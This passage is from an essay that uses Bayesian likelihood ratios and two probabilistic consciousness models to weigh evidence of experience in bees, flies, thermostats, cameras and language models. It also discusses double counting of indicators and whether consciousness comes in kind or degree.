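Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 systems have experience. The prior probability that a system has experience, before we know anything else about it, is then 0.10. Now suppose that a feature is present in 90 per cent of the systems with experience and 60 per cent of those without. The feature is then present in 90 systems with experience and 540 without, so a system with the feature has a probability of 90/630, or about 0.14, of having experience. If only 10 per cent of the systems without experience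 had the feature, the probability would be 90/180, or 0.50.

| Systems with experience that have the feature | Systems without experience that have it | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the feature is present | Probability if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, designers install the feature in 90 per cent of cameras whether or not any camera has experience. The ratio is therefore 1, and finding the feature in a camera doesn't change the probability that the camera has experience. This is why designed signs of feeling are weaker evidence, and why we can consistently treat the same feature as evidence of experience in a bee but not in a camera.

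The last column shows that a missing feature can matter too. *Can a marker approach exclude?* links how much a missing marker matters to how researchers chose it. If they chose it because of what experience is supposed to do, they have more reason to count its absence against a system than if they chose it by analogy with people.

If the presence of a feature raises the probability of experience, its absence must lower it, but the two effects can be very unequal. Suppose that 10 per cent of systems with experience can speak and only 1 per cent of those without can. Speech would then be strong evidence of experience, with a likelihood ratio of 10, but silence would lower a starting probability of 0.10 only to 0.09. A bee's failure to talk, or to recognise itself in a mirror, is therefore very weak evidence that it lacks experience.

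The prior can matter as much as the evidence. The feature with a ratio of 9 raises a prior of 0.01 to only 0.08, but it raises a prior of 0.50 to 0.90. Two people could agree about every experiment on bees and still disagree about whether bees have experience, because one of them thought it much more likely to begin with.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, tried to reduce this problem by giving every system the same prior probability of consciousness, one in six. They chose this prior partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. Their model combines 206 indicators with 13 views of consciousness, and weights each view by how plausible a small group of experts found it. The resulting probabilities were 0.85 for humans, 0.49 for chickens and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The figure for humans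 seems too low because the model ignores what people know from their own experience. For chickens, the result ranged from 0.20 on higher-order theories to 0.82 on a view that emphasises controlling a body to reach goals.

Shiller and colleagues do not endorse these probabilities, because a different prior would change them a great deal. They are more confident in how the systems rank and in whether the evidence raised or lowered each probability. But even these results depend on likelihood ratios that nobody can calculate by counting cases, because we have no independent list of which systems have experience.

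### A fly and a thermostat in the same model

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to assess a fly and a thermostat. It describes the fly's indicator settings as "fabricated" to demonstrate the method, so the figures for the fly show how the model behaves but are not evidence about real flies.

The model starts from the idea that theories of consciousness differ on how detailed a description of a system must be to include what matters for experience. It has 37 indicators across five levels of description, which range from outward behaviour to the interaction between an organism and its environment. Chandaria and colleagues give the fly's settings in their text and in a chart.

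| Level | What it describes | Indicators | Fly's indicators in the chart | Fly's indicators in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the system does | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Computation | How it processes information | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Causal structure | How its physical parts affect one another | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Organism | How it maintains and regulates itself | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Organism and environment | How its body and surroundings interact | 8 | 8 | "Most" |

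The settings described in the text differ slightly from those used in the chart. For behaviour, the text lists only three indicators (responses that fit the importance of events, coherence across contexts and spontaneous activity), but the chart includes a fourth. The chart also counts all eight indicators at the last level, where a caption refers only to "most" of them. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results would need to know which settings produced them.

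For each level, the model estimates the probability that the system has the kind of organisation that theories at that level consider sufficient for experience. It then takes a weighted average:

P(experience) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

Each p is the probability for one level, and each w is how likely we think that level is to be the one that matters. The weights sum to 1. A functionalist who thinks that experience depends on information processing would give most weight to computation, while someone who agrees with Seth about living bodies would give more to the organism.

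| Weights | Fly | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.913 | 0.000 |
| 40% each on behaviour and computation | 0.841 | 0.000 |
| 40% each on organism, and on organism and environment | 0.976 | 0.000 |

The fly does well partly because evidence at one level affects the others in the model. If a system has the right organisation at one level, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 that it also has it at the next, less detailed level. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.2. Suppose we are certain that a system has the right organisation as an organism and know nothing else about it. The probability for causal structure is then 0.80, for computation 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and for behaviour about 0.61.

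The fly scores close to 1 at the two most detailed levels. Its average over all five levels is 0.913, so the other three must average about 0.86, even though the fly has only about half of the indicators at those levels. Evidence at the detailed levels therefore raises the scores at the less detailed ones. Evidence at the less detailed levels has much less effect on the detailed ones, because many systems could behave alike without being alike inside.

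Chandaria and colleagues also assessed large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on a generous reading of the evidence. When behaviour and computation had most of the weight, the models scored 0.793, close to the fly's 0.841. When the two most detailed levels had most of the weight, the models scored 0.099 and the fly 0.976. The other settings were the same each time, so the gap between the fly and the models depended almost entirely on which theories someone finds plausible.

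Chandaria and colleagues did not assess a camera, but their indicators suggest roughly where the four versions would fall. The bare sensor and the automatic camera would be at the bottom with the thermostat. The automatic camera's ability to adjust its exposure to the light would probably not raise its score, because they credited the thermostat with responding appropriately and with a kind of self-regulation, and it still scored 0.000.

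The tracking camera would probably score low too, though not at the bottom. It selects what to follow, and its own movements change its view, so it might meet a few of the indicators for computation and for interaction with its environment. But it has no needs to regulate, and its conventional processor would count against it on causal structure.

The robot camera is much harder to judge. A strict assessor might say that recharging a battery is not self-maintenance in the required sense, while a generous one might grant several of the organism indicators. Chandaria and colleagues randomly gave an imaginary system about half of the indicators at each level, and it scored 0.294 with equal weights. The robot camera might score well below or above this, because some indicators count for more than others and the more detailed levels affect the rest.

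### What the numbers assume

Some of the indicators assume part of what they are meant to test. The one for valenced affect requires "a felt quality of better or worse", so counting it as present in a fly assumes that the fly feels something. Chandaria and colleagues count it as present because flies approach some things and avoid others, but bacteria do that too. A more neutral definition would mention only behaviour or brain activity, but the indicator would then be weaker evidence of experience.

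Markers that do not mention feeling can instead be too easy to meet. The Faunalytics research summary *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* describes an argument based on pain-related behaviours and biological structures. Researchers had used these markers to support sentience in octopuses and crabs, but they also provide substantial evidence of sentience in the nematode *C. elegans*. Either this worm is a better candidate for sentience than most people thought or the markers are weaker than they seemed, and we can't use the markers themselves to decide which.

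The strength of each indicator is also uncertain. Chandaria and colleagues took their estimates from Shiller and colleagues' model and converted them in a way that makes each indicator count for more. They also used a single set of estimates based on humans, although they warn that an indicator's strength can change from one kind of system to another. For instance, a test that can't be applied to an insect should have a likelihood ratio of 1, so that not passing it doesn't count against the insect.

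Comparing the two models shows why their probabilities should not be taken literally. Shiller and colleagues' model gave 0.49 for a chicken, and Chandaria and colleagues' gave 0.913 for a fly, but hardly anyone would conclude that flies are more likely than chickens to have experience. The models use different settings and methods, and the data for one of the two animals were made up.

Both models also treat related indicators as independent once we know whether the system has the broader feature they indicate. Shiller and colleagues illustrate the danger with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and checks it by buying another copy of the same newspaper, which gives him no new evidence. Similarly, a fly's ability to track its direction might count three times, as evidence of a world model, of recurrent processing and of a stable perspective, even though one circuit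 produces it.

Double counting can have a large effect. If the prior is 0.10, an ability with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 0.25. If we list the same ability under five names and treat them as independent, we multiply the odds by 3 five times, or by 243 in total, and the probability rises to 0.96. Chandaria and colleagues' model is particularly vulnerable to double counting because its seven indicators for causal structure are versions of its seven for computation. Shiller and colleagues think that grouping related indicators under shared features reduces the problem, but they do not claim that grouping eliminates it.

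The thermostat's score is also a weak test. Chandaria and colleagues use it, along with a human's score of 1.000, to check whether the model gives sensible answers in easy cases. But the thermostat lacks 35 of the 37 indicators, so its score depends on counting their absence as evidence against experience. Chalmers, who tentatively suggested that thermostats might have very simple experience, could reasonably object that most of these indicators concern complicated minds and are weak evidence about simple ones.

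These problems make the final probabilities unreliable, but the method is still useful for working out why people disagree. If one person puts the bee at 0.9 and another at 0.2, they can compare their priors, weights and settings. An experiment might settle a disagreement about whether bees have a certain ability, but not one about whether experience depends on computation or on a living body.

### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

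A 0.3 probability that the robot camera has experience is an estimate of how likely it is to have any, not of how much it has compared with a bee. Shiller and colleagues treat consciousness as either present or absent, but acknowledge that this is controversial. They suggest that people who think consciousness comes in degrees could perhaps read the results as estimates of how much a system has.

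One reason to expect a sharp boundary is that even faint experience is experience. Either there is something it is like to be a bee or there is nothing, and it is hard to imagine a case in between. But almost every feature in the table comes in degrees. If experience depends on such features, a sharp boundary would mean that one more neuron or one slightly stronger connection could make the difference between feeling nothing and feeling something. This is possible but would be surprising, and we have no idea where the boundary would be.

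A gradual scale avoids this, and it fits Wilkins's claim that only complexity separates a camera from a person. But the criteria in the table don't form a single scale. The robot camera has a more detailed body model than anyone has shown in a bee, while the bee has far more at stake in what it does, so neither ranks higher overall. A scale can also include zero, so even if bees have less experience than people, cameras might have none.

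A third possibility is that having a mind depends on a cluster of features that tend to occur together, none of which is necessary. Being alive seems to work like this. Living things usually grow, use energy and reproduce, but a mule is alive even though it normally can't reproduce, and a fire grows and uses fuel without being alive. This view allows borderline cases but still separates things with most of the features from things with almost none.

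The features must be connected to one another, or the cluster is only a list of things that bees happen to have. In a bee they seem connected. A bee needs nectar, so it benefits from learning which colours lead to nectar, and it can use what it has learned only if it can recognise those colours in changing light and steer towards them. The features are easier to separate in the robot camera, where an engineer could remove the battery monitor without changing the object recognition.

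It is less clear whether the proposed markers of experience form a cluster across animals. Bees appear to have all three of the learning abilities that Birch discusses, but Faunalytics' *How Should We Go About Looking For Invertebrate Consciousness?* points out that researchers do not know how consistently these abilities occur together across species. If they usually do, a common mechanism might explain them, but if animals have them in every combination, the case for a cluster would be much weaker.

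The cluster view seems the best account of how a bee differs from the simpler cameras in having a mind. It makes the robot camera a borderline case, which seems right because so many of its entries in the table depend on what engineers add to it. The view is less satisfactory for experience, because a cluster has borderline members and we don't know what borderline experience would be.

There could be a real difference between a camera and an insect even if small steps lead from one to the other. Suppose that 1,000 small changes would turn an automatic camera into a machine that does everything a bee does. No single change seems enough to create a mind, but it doesn't follow that all of them together are not enough. If each change contributed a thousandth of the difference, nobody would notice any one of them, yet together they would make up the whole difference. In the same way, a child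 grows by only a fraction of a millimetre a day but becomes much taller over the years.

Some small steps also have large effects. An autofocus lens eventually settles with a gain of 1.9, for example, but swings further and further out with a gain of 2.1. If an engineer raised the gain by a hundredth at a time, the lens would stop settling once the gain reached 2. A brain might also change abruptly as it gradually becomes more complex, though nobody has shown that experience begins this way.

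Open Philanthropy describes a more interesting series, in which software agents show the features of human consciousness more and more fully. Eventually researchers might struggle to name a feature that the latest agent lacks, and might begin to doubt that human consciousness involves anything more. A functionalist would take that doubt seriously, whereas Seth or Tononi would say the agent could still lack the right body or physical structure. The argument depends on what the last agent can do, not on how small the steps were. Even if that agent had experience, that would give us no reason to think the automatic camera at the start of the series did.
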